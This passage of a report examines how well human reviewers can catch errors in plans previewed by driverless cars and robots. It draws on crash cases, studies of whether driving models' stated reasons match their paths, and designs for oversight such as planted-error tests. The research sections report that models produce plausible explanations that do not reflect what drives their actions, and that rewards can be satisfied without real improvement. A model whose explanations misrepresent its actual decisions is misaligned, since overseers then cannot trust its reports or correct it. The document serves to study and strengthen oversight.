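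Volvo's collision-avoidance system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving, used a separate world model. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the system avoided her in 17. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving the driver more than a second to react. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. The case still illustrates that a machine, like a person, can provide independent evidence if it has its own sensors and its own way of interpreting their data.

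KQED's *Safety Agency* reproduces a frame from a playback of Uber's data, about 1.3 seconds before the crash. The frame shows the centres of the mapped lanes, distances ahead in metres, and the path the car had travelled. It helped investigators, who already knew how the drive ended and could pause the playback at any point, but a supervisor would have had to interpret it live.

### San Francisco, 2023: an impact the software misread

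On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, as it would after a minor collision. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, for about 20 feet.

A preview of the manoeuvre would have shown a short path to the side of the road, with no one in the way. After a minor side collision, this would have been a good plan because it clears the lane for other traffic. With the woman under the car, the plan would have looked just as safe, because the software was no longer tracking her. A supervisor who saw only the path and the note "side impact" would have had no reason to reject it.

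The car's cameras held better evidence. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, reported that a wide-angle camera on the left side had recorded the woman's lower legs from the impact until the car finally stopped. An agent who saw that footage could have told the car to stay where it was. But the car moved off again within seconds, so the agent could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited for approval.

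A person who knew only that the taxi had just braked hard for a pedestrian should also have been suspicious, because someone who was in front of the car a moment ago and has vanished from the drawing may well be under it. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one, without the software or a remote agent having to work out where the person is.

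### Tesla: when the cameras can't see

The software can also be wrong about how well it sees. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving after crashes in poor visibility. When it closed the first stage of the investigation, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to detect that the system's view had deteriorated and to warn the driver appropriately. It listed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

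CleanTechnica (2026) quotes NHTSA's concern that the software misses common conditions such as glare and "airborne obscurants" (dust or fog, for example). In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until just before the crash. CarScoops reports that the software may also fail to detect other vehicles in low visibility, and that the investigation now covers more than 3.2 million cars.

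A driver in one of these situations would probably have seen a normal-looking display on the dashboard. If the cameras can't pick out a stopped lorry in the glare, the screen shows an empty lane with the blue line running through it. A warning about poor visibility could help, but the software has to base it on the same poor images.

Fog and low sun impair the driver's eyes as well as the car's sensors, so she is less able than usual to check the preview against the road, but she knows the weather is bad and can rely less on the preview. Suppose the software misses one stopped vehicle in 20 in clear weather and one in two in fog, and never shows one that is not there. An empty lane on the screen then reduces the odds that a vehicle is there by a factor of 20 in clear weather, but only by a factor of two in fog. The preview looks the same in both cases, so she cannot tell from the screen which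 factor applies.

NHTSA hasn't established that Tesla's system is defective. In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked Tesla for more information about whether the software alerts drivers early enough for them to respond. The nine crashes come from company reports and the news media, so we can't use them to estimate how often the software misjudges how well it can see or how often drivers compensate.

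### Waymo: flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

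A preview could have shown this error, unlike that of a car that mistakes a flooded dip for dry road, because the software had the hazard in its model and chose a bad plan anyway. If the preview had shown the water, a supervisor would have seen the planned path running into it and could have stopped the car without any other evidence. If it had shown only the path and a lower speed, she might have taken the lower speed as a sign that the car was being careful.

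Nobody was in the car, and Waymo doesn't mention a request to its remote staff in the filing. A preview that shows an error helps only if somebody is looking at it, and remote staff see a taxi's plan only when the software requests help.

As an interim fix, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when all 3,791 affected cars could drive. The fix relied on background knowledge, so a car stays off a fast road that is likely to flood, whatever its sensors detect there. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

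### Waymo: closed lanes

The recalls over closed freeway lanes include both visible and hidden errors. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible reasons why its cars had driven into freeway construction zones: the software failed to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

In six events in Phoenix in April, cars didn't recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. A preview would have shown a line along an open ramp, which looks like any other freeway entry. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes those events to one or both of the two causes but doesn't say how many events each one caused.

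If the software had recognised the cones but put another hazard first, a preview could have shown the planned path passing between them. If it had failed to recognise the zone, the screen might have shown a few stray cones or none. So a preview would have shown at most seven of the 13 errors (54%), and possibly none. That maximum of 54% is a rough real counterpart to the invented 60%, but we can't infer the share for other kinds of error from 13 incidents in one company's freeway driving.

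Many of the closures could in principle have been known from sources outside the car. Waymo described the Phoenix zones as pre-planned, so a list of scheduled roadworks would have been independent evidence of them. The company's remedy included better identification of such zones, software changes and more scope for remote assistance once a car has entered one. Remote staff can't help much if the software hasn't recognised that the car is in a construction zone, unless something else alerts them.

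Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California's DMV banned its cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covered 4,488 cars, and Waymo had no final fix at the end of November.

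### A police car that nobody may pass

KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* reports that the California ban also came after a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a "traffic break". In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, often so that others can clear debris ahead. Rivers writes that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

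A preview might have shown the patrol car's position and speed correctly, along with a path through the free space beside it. The plan could have looked like a reasonable way to pass a slow vehicle. It was wrong because passing was forbidden, which no sign or marking on the road showed.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes being confused by his first traffic break after he moved to California. He slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because he assumed that an officer swerving with the lights on didn't want drivers to speed past. A reviewer with the same common sense could have rejected the plan without knowing the name of the manoeuvre. Waymo hasn't said publicly whether its software failed to recognise the patrol car's lights or recognised them but had no rule for what they meant. If it failed to recognise them, the drawing would have shown an ordinary slow car,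 and the reviewer would also have needed the video.

### The officer who disappeared

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer and then briefly lost sight of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car enthusiasts' page and a weaker source, gives more detail from Waymo's filing. On 8 May 2026, a car stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

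A preview drawn just before the car moved would have shown a path across an empty junction, with no officer. A live camera picture from the same moment might have looked much the same, because the officer and the other vehicle were both out of sight. A person in the driving seat would have remembered the officer's hand from a few seconds earlier, but a remote agent who first saw the scene at that moment would not have known about it. Waymo's remote screen offers a recording of the last few moments, but the agent would have needed a reason to play it.

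## Do learned driving and robot models do what their previews say?

The previews in the last section would have shown the software's plan correctly, even where that plan was based on an error about the road. In some newer cars and robots, the preview can also differ from the plan.

In a conventional driving system, the screen can show the path that the planner has computed and the car will follow. A vision-language-action model uses one neural network to detect objects, predict their movements and plan. The network takes in camera images and text and generates the vehicle's or robot's movements. It can also generate a written reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian". It learns in training to match the reason to the movement, but nothing in its design guarantees a match, so it can generate "slow down" together with a path that speeds up.

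### A sentence and a path from one network

Researchers have tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models particularly closely. NVIDIA announced the family in January 2026 and released its largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, that August, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. The company suggests using this model offline, to teach smaller models that run in cars and to label and evaluate driving data (*Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*).

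*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an earlier model, which drove a test car through city traffic without human intervention. A language model takes in two seconds of video and the car's recent motion, then generates a short text that links a decision to its cause. A smaller network, the "action expert", turns random noise into a path for the next six seconds. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert uses both this text and the language model's internal data about the images and the car's motion. It can therefore generate a path from the images and give the text little weight.

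The explanations in NVIDIA's training examples also came from outsiders. Human annotators and AI models wrote them after seeing what a human driver did over the next six seconds, though they could cite only causes visible beforehand. The model learned to produce plausible explanations of driving, which may not describe its own computation.

A drawn path can also mislead if it isn't the one the car follows. In training, the language model learned to write the path as a string of 128 symbols, but only the action expert's path steers the car. The action expert starts from random noise, so running it again can produce a different path, as with the random planners for robot arms. Designers can avoid both problems by drawing the exact path sent to the car's controls, but they have no similar fix for the sentence.

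Alpamayo-R1 produces a reason and a path in 99 milliseconds, so it could generate about ten reasons a second, far more than a driver could read. The reasons are more useful to engineers and automatic checks. NVIDIA writes that they help developers diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action, but they can do this only if they reflect what produced the path. NVIDIA's published scores for Alpamayo 2 Super cover path accuracy, reasoning, question answering and simulated driving, but not how often the reason and path agree.

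### What happens when researchers change the reason

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compares driving models trained with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning barely changed planning scores, while removing data on the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. The researchers proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. But comparing differently trained models can't show whether a particular model uses the reasoning it has just generated.

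In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving models' stated reasons affect the paths they plan. They let four models generate reasons, edited the text, and had each model recompute its path from the same images. In one edit they deleted the reason, and in another a language model rewrote the decision, for example from nudging left round a truck to nudging right. Any new wording might disturb the path, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They also blanked the cameras to see how much the path changed without images.

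The first two columns of figures give the average shift in the path as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. The last column comes from a separate test of unedited reasons that mentioned going left or right.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | About 0% | Too few cases |
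| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | About 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

Deleting the reason hardly changed Alpamayo-1.5's path. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path about 2 metres more than paraphrasing it did. That is a small shift over six seconds, because a car that stops instead of continuing at 10 metres per second ends up tens of metres further back.

A weak response to a false reason could be a good sign. If the cameras show a truck on the left and the edited text puts it on the right, a safe model should go by the cameras. We can't tell from the experiment whether a model ignores its reasons or overrules bad ones, but in both cases the stated reason has limited influence on where the car goes.

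Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in one scene, and its predicted path did not change. Across 13 models, they found almost no correlation between how accurately a model answered questions about a scene and how accurately it predicted a path (r = −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

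### Does the unedited reason match the path?

Someone reading a preview mainly needs to know whether it predicts the machine's movement. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side named in its stated reason in 46% of cases, and Alpamayo-R1's did in 49%, which is about as often as if the side had been chosen by coin toss.

The test may understate how often the stated reason and the path agree, because Manalu and colleagues judged the side only from where the path ended. On a road that bends right, a car could nudge left round a truck, as its reason described, and still finish on the right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart on one set of scenes, which suggests that many were full turns, which are easier to classify.

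AutoVLA's path usually matched the direction it stated, even though rewriting the stated decision had little effect on the path. This is possibly because the model receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which could determine both the stated decision and the path. The stated decision would then predict the turn well but explain it poorly. A supervisor could use it to know which way the car will go, but an engineer investigating a crash could draw the wrong conclusion about why the car turned.

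Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the camera images. When they erased an object that a model had cited in its reason, such as a truck or traffic cone, the new reason no longer mentioned it. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed from nudging right for a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. Someone who saw only the text would have thought the car had changed its plan.

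### Robots that state the next step

Some robot models generate a list of steps before they move. The model in *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes out the full plan, the steps already done and the next step. In one example, the written next step is to pick up a can of soup, but the robot grasps the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the written steps were always correct, and most failures happened because the robot's movements didn't follow them.

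Wu and colleagues therefore added a check before each movement:

1. The model proposes several sequences of movements for the stated step.
2. A simulation predicts the outcome of each sequence.
3. A separate vision-language model compares the outcomes with the stated step.
4. The robot carries out the sequence that fits best.

The check improved success by 8% on familiar tasks, and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of skills. In simulated tasks, the method can predict outcomes by running parallel copies of the robot's environment, but a robot in a real kitchen would have to rely on a less exact simulation. If the model states a wrong step, the check also makes the robot more likely to carry it out. The check would be most useful where a person has already approved the step, because the robot's movement would then be more likely to match what the person approved.

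*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures the link between text and movement in another way, by making a robot model act after only some of its reasoning steps and comparing that action with the final one. A large difference shows that the remaining text affected the action, but not that the robot followed its meaning. For instance, AutoVLA's path changed more when researchers deleted the reason than when they rewrote its decision.

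### Robots that generate a video first

Other robot models use a generated video as the plan. A video generator produces a clip of the task from a camera picture and an instruction, and a second network works out motor commands to reproduce the movement. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) puts faithfulness first among the requirements for this second network, meaning its commands should reliably reproduce the predicted movement.

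If the clip shows the gripper reaching for the wrong cup, a person watching can stop the robot. But the generator receives the goal as an input, so it will probably tend to show the robot succeeding. A clip of a successful grasp is therefore weak evidence that the real grasp will succeed.

The clip may also show a movement the robot can't make, a problem *EVA* (2026) calls the "executability gap". Even when the clip looks normal, the commands taken from it can exceed the robot's limits on speed or acceleration. *EVA* reduced the problem by penalizing jerky movements and exceeded limits when training the generator, which also improved task success.

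In some designs, the robot doesn't follow the finished video, or follows it only part of the way. In *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025), a second network computes the movements from the generator's hidden layers. *VAG* (2026) generates video and movements at the same time. The robot in *Veo-Act* (2026) follows commands taken from a video until it is about to interact with the object, when another model takes over. That model receives camera views, the robot's state and the instruction, but not the video, so its grasp may differ from the one a person approved in the video.

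*VAG* and *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025) show frames from generated videos beside pictures of a real robot doing the same task. These selected examples show that a robot's movements can match the video, but not how often they do. Task success doesn't measure this either, because a robot could deliver a cup successfully while carrying it over a laptop that it avoided in the video. To measure agreement, researchers would need to run a random sample of videos on a robot and count how many movements matched, including those in failed runs.

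### Training models to agree with themselves

During training, developers can reward a model when its reason and path agree. For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA converted each path into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and used fixed rules to compare them with the behaviour described in the reason. A score of 1 would mean every pair matched.

After learning from human driving, a small version of the model had an agreement score of 0.62. When NVIDIA then rewarded only the quality of the written reasons, the grade for the reasons rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the agreement score fell to 0.53. A developer who looked only at the reasons would have thought the preview had improved. Adding a reward for agreement raised the agreement score to 0.85 and brought the paths closer to those of human drivers.

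Training can therefore make a preview much more accurate. But NVIDIA measured the improvement with the same rules it had used as the reward, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to satisfy those rules. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 had only imitation training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently to changes in its reasons, but its stated direction matched its path no more often than Alpamayo-R1's did.

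Even at 0.85, about one path in seven doesn't match its reason. An automatic check that rejected every mismatch would refuse those plans, though most of them are probably sound. NVIDIA counted a path as a mismatch when its rules couldn't interpret the reason, so the true mismatch rate may be lower.

### Agreement about the wrong scene

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that agreement between reason and path is necessary but not sufficient. A model could compute its path without using the text and still produce text that fits. In their strictest definition, the path depends on the scene only through the text. If o is what the cameras record, z the text and a the path, this means

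p(a | z, o) = p(a | z).

No practical car should meet this condition exactly, because "nudge right" doesn't specify how far, and the car needs its cameras to find the edge of the lane. Foutter and colleagues instead trained a model called Pinocchio to check five links, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the stated manoeuvre. They used its judgements as a reward. The table shows results on about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, judged by Google's Gemini model.

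| Training | Description fits scene | Path fits stated manoeuvre | All five links hold | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48% | 60% | 28% | 6.1 m |
| Plus reward for accurate paths | 52% | 74% | 43% | 4.2 m |
| Plus rewards for accurate paths and consistency | 69% | 83% | 61% | 4.3 m |

The consistency reward improved every link but slightly reduced accuracy. In the last row, the path fitted the stated manoeuvre more often than the description fitted the scene, so in at least 13% of the scenarios the path matched the stated manoeuvre even though the description was wrong about the road. That figure is rough, because Gemini disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 13% of the descriptions the judges checked.

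If the model misses a worker behind some cones, it can generate "lane clear, keep speed" and a straight path at constant speed. The sentence and path agree, but both are wrong because of the same perception error. A check that only compares the two would pass this plan.

Agreement also doesn't ensure safe driving. When NVIDIA added the reward for agreement to the reward for good reasons, the share of close encounters with other road users went from 5.8% to 6.2%, a small difference that may be due to chance. The share fell to 3.7% only after NVIDIA added a separate reward for safety.

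Foutter and colleagues also used an AI image editor to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's reason and path were both appropriate and agreed with each other in 4.6% of the scenes (about three), compared with 7.6% (about five) for the model trained for consistency. This difference is very weak evidence that the training helped. AI-generated images were also new to all the models, which may have made them perform worse than they would with real hazards.

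The consistency-trained model's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its written reason did so in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the car would have reacted to a danger that its explanation didn't properly address.

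## What would make approval a real check?

Approval works as a check only if the reviewer can see the error, has time to look for it, and can reject the plan without serious consequences. Designers can improve all three conditions, but most of the evidence comes from quizzes and simulated missions, and very little comes from people approving the movements of real cars or robots.

### A camera picture beside the plan

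A raw camera picture is independent evidence, so it can show the reviewer an object that the software missed or mislabelled. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) describes a remote operator's screen with video at the top, an interactive drawing of the car's world model in the middle, and the button for approving the trajectory at the bottom.

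*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) describes perception modification, a concept in which the operator corrects the world model itself. The software then plans with the corrected model, so one correction can improve every plan that depends on it, though a wrong correction would also affect all of those plans.

Neither paper reports how many errors people caught using its design. The best support is indirect and comes from the experiments with RoboLeader and the robot-arm headset, in which people could check a plan against independent evidence. The drawback is that comparing the two pictures takes time.

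### The reviewer's own answer first

People who see a proposal tend to stop looking for alternatives, as the flight-planning pilots did. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this tendency, for example by making people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps online with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants had to answer before seeing its suggestion and could then change their minds. Others had to click to see the suggestion, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it.

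| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

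Forcing did not improve results over all the meals. The averages imply that it improved them by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and probably worsened them by about 5 when the AI was right. If only two plans in 1,000 were unsafe, the same changes would produce about 130 extra mistakes on sound plans for each additional unsafe plan caught. The 5-point loss is uncertain, but even a one-point loss would produce about 26.

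People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, much as in the first RoboLeader experiment.

Later results are mixed. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people had to wait 10 seconds before deciding, but only when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. This reduced over-reliance and made final decisions more accurate, and it delays people less than pausing on every decision would. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

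A remote agent could mark the lane she would take before the screen shows the software's route, and look again if the two differ. This could help her catch bad plans based on a correct model of the scene, and hidden errors if she also has the video. Marking the lane would add several seconds to each request. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to plans that an AI proposes for writing tasks, and warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

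### Several plans and their differences

Showing a second plan gives the reviewer something to compare with the first. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* includes a design in which the car suggests several paths and the operator chooses one. The choice is easier if the screen also shows how the paths differ, for example that the left route crosses a bus lane and the right route requires a 40-second wait.

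In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. An adviser recommended one as Plan A and was right 75% of the time. Participants chose more accurately when the screen showed how the adviser made its calculations as well as how it weighted each vehicle's capabilities. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which uses a similar task, reports that the benefit in its researchers' earlier studies was 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

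*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, reports that more transparency raised both correct acceptances and correct rejections in some studies. This suggests that people judged plans better, since mere suspicion would have made them reject more good plans too. The experiments with two vehicles always offered two plans, so they are evidence for showing reasons but not for adding a second plan.

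Reasons help only if they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A note that a route crosses a bus lane meets this condition because the agent can check it at a glance.

Showing the reviewer extra plans can't reveal an error in the world model that produced them all. If the software hasn't detected a worker, the worker will be missing from every option. The screen also needs a "none of these" button, or the reviewer may settle for the less dangerous of two bad plans.

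### Marks on what the software is unsure of

If the software marks a lane line it can't read, the reviewer can see where to look. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans are unsafe, and the software marks 200 plans as uncertain, including 16 of the unsafe ones. Then 8% of the marked plans are unsafe, compared with 0.5% of the rest, so she can spend most of her time on the marked plans.

Telling people how confident a system is overall seems to help little. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that telling people how confident the adviser was did not improve accuracy. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants saw a percentage when the AI was unsure of its suggestion, and they did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Neither experiment tested marking uncertainty at a particular place in a scene, which would give a reviewer more to act on.

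But the marks also give her good reason to skim the 800 unmarked plans, so she is less likely to catch the four among them in which the software is confidently wrong.

### Enough time and a cheap refusal

Limiting the number of requests per person allows more attention to each plan, but doubling the time per request roughly doubles staffing costs. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people handled requests from up to four vehicles at once at simulated roadworks. Of the three ways of directing the vehicles that the study compared, trajectory guidance led to the fewest resolved requests. The number of requests resolved doesn't show how many a person can handle before starting to approve bad plans.

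Time to review a plan is of little use if refusing it gets the reviewer into trouble. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, the car holds its position while the operator decides, so refusing a plan only makes the wait longer. The operator can also stop the car after approving a plan if something looks wrong.

The statistical model behind d′ gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2.2, like the RoboLeader participants who saw reasons, and two plans in 1,000 are unsafe. If she minimizes the total harm from her mistakes, the model predicts these rates.

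| How many times worse an unsafe approval is than a needless refusal | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 25 | 40% | 0.7% |
| 250 | 78% | 8% |

Making refusals a tenth as burdensome moves the reviewer from the second row to the third and nearly doubles her catch rate without any change in her skill. She would then refuse about 80 sound plans in 1,000. If each refusal sent the plan to a colleague for 30 seconds, the second reviews would add 40 minutes to the roughly eight hours of first reviews.

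Airport security already works this way. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how a screener who suspects a bag sends it for a secondary search, typically an explosive trace test and a hand search.

The second reviewer should judge the plan on their own. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, summarises a flight-simulator experiment in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as single pilots. Participants did better if the researchers had told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output.

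Refusing a plan can create a hazard, such as a car stopped in a freeway lane or in front of a fire engine. Employers also have to stop counting the extra seconds against the agent, or she will still be penalized for refusing even when it barely inconveniences the passenger.

### Planted errors

A company can't tell whether any of these measures works unless it knows how often its reviewers catch unsafe plans, and real unsafe plans are too rare for it to measure that rate quickly.

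Airports have the same problem because very few passengers carry bombs. Many of them use threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of an ordinary bag. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports use it to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

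A taxi company could likewise mix recorded scenes with known bad plans into an agent's normal requests. No car would act on her answer, and the screen would tell her afterwards that it was a test. If she catches a share p of n planted errors, a standard 95% interval for her true catch rate is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Planted | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
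| 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

With 100 planted errors, a manager could tell a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches half, but not from one who catches 75%. If a reviewer answers 300 requests per shift and one in 100 contains a planted error, she would need about 33 shifts, or nearly seven weeks, to see 100 of them. A team of 70 would see 210 in a single shift, so a company can measure the team's catch rate much sooner than any one person's.

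Planting errors also raises the catch rate it is meant to measure. Adding ten planted errors for every 1,000 real requests increases the share of bad plans from 0.2% to about 1.2%. If the same reviewer considered missing an unsafe plan and rejecting a safe one equally bad, she would then catch about 18% of unsafe plans instead of 4%. This is a benefit, but the measured rate would hold only while the tests continued.

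The tests must also resemble real failures. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, and a screener who recognises the fakes could score well and still miss a real bomb. For plan previews, the test set should include hidden errors as well as visible ones. For example, an engineer could delete a worker from the drawing but leave him in the video. The set should also include sound plans that look strange, so a reviewer can't get a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual.

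Tests with planted errors suit remote staff, who work from a screen. Planting a dangerous lane change in a car on a public road would be unsafe, so researchers would have to test drivers in simulators. Teams could test rover planners during a rehearsal, provided they had a reliable way to remove the planted errors before transmission.

### Checks that don't depend on the reviewer

After approval, a machine can check its plan against what it senses. The plan already contains predictions, such as where the car and each nearby cyclist will be in two seconds. If a prediction is off by more than a set limit, the machine stops and asks for approval again. Slip checks on Mars rovers work this way, as does Auriga's comparison of a robot arm's actual and predicted positions.

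The limit has to allow for measurement error. Suppose a car measures its position with a typical error of 10 cm (one standard deviation) and stops whenever a reading is more than 30 cm off. Random error alone would exceed the limit in about 0.27% of readings, which at ten readings a second means 97 false stops an hour. If the car stopped only after three such readings in a row, false stops would fall to about one in 1,400 hours, assuming the errors are independent. Real sensor errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so the true rate would be higher. Waiting for the extra readings would also delay each stop by 0.2 seconds, or 2 metres at 10 metres per second.

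This check can catch wrong physics, changes made after the preview, and movement that differs from it. It might also have helped in Tempe, if Uber's software had kept its record of the woman's earlier positions.

The predictions in a wrong plan can also be correct. If a car plans to pass a stopped school bus and predicts an empty lane, the prediction is correct until a child steps out. Stopping must also be safe in the situation, and somebody has to work that out in advance.

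### What the law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's official copy as of 27 July 2026, requires that people be able to effectively oversee the AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The provider must enable them to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name.

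For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. Checking separately matters, given that the flight crews did no better than single pilots.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

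Even then, Article 14 will reach cars and factory robots only indirectly. For AI safety components in road vehicles, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain vehicle rules, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XIII*, a law firm's copy of the Act from before the 2026 changes. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery, including industrial robots, to its own sector's rules. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

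*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The evidence on design supports this. Telling people about the bias helped in the flight simulator, but teaching drivers what the car couldn't detect did not stop them from crashing on Volvo's test track. The reviewer's employer largely determines caseloads and the consequences of refusing a plan.

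Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure a catch rate, and no regulator of cars, driverless taxis or industrial robots appears to do so. California's rules for remote staff cover licences, training and the power to stop a car. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator on AI decisions about people, comes closer. It calls for manageable caseloads and a log of the decisions that reviewers override, and lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. The log shows how often reviewers disagree with the AI, but not how many errors they miss. Airport screening is the clearest precedent for a duty to measure catch rates, since many countries already require screening to include projected threats, and an airport can calculate a catch rate from the results.
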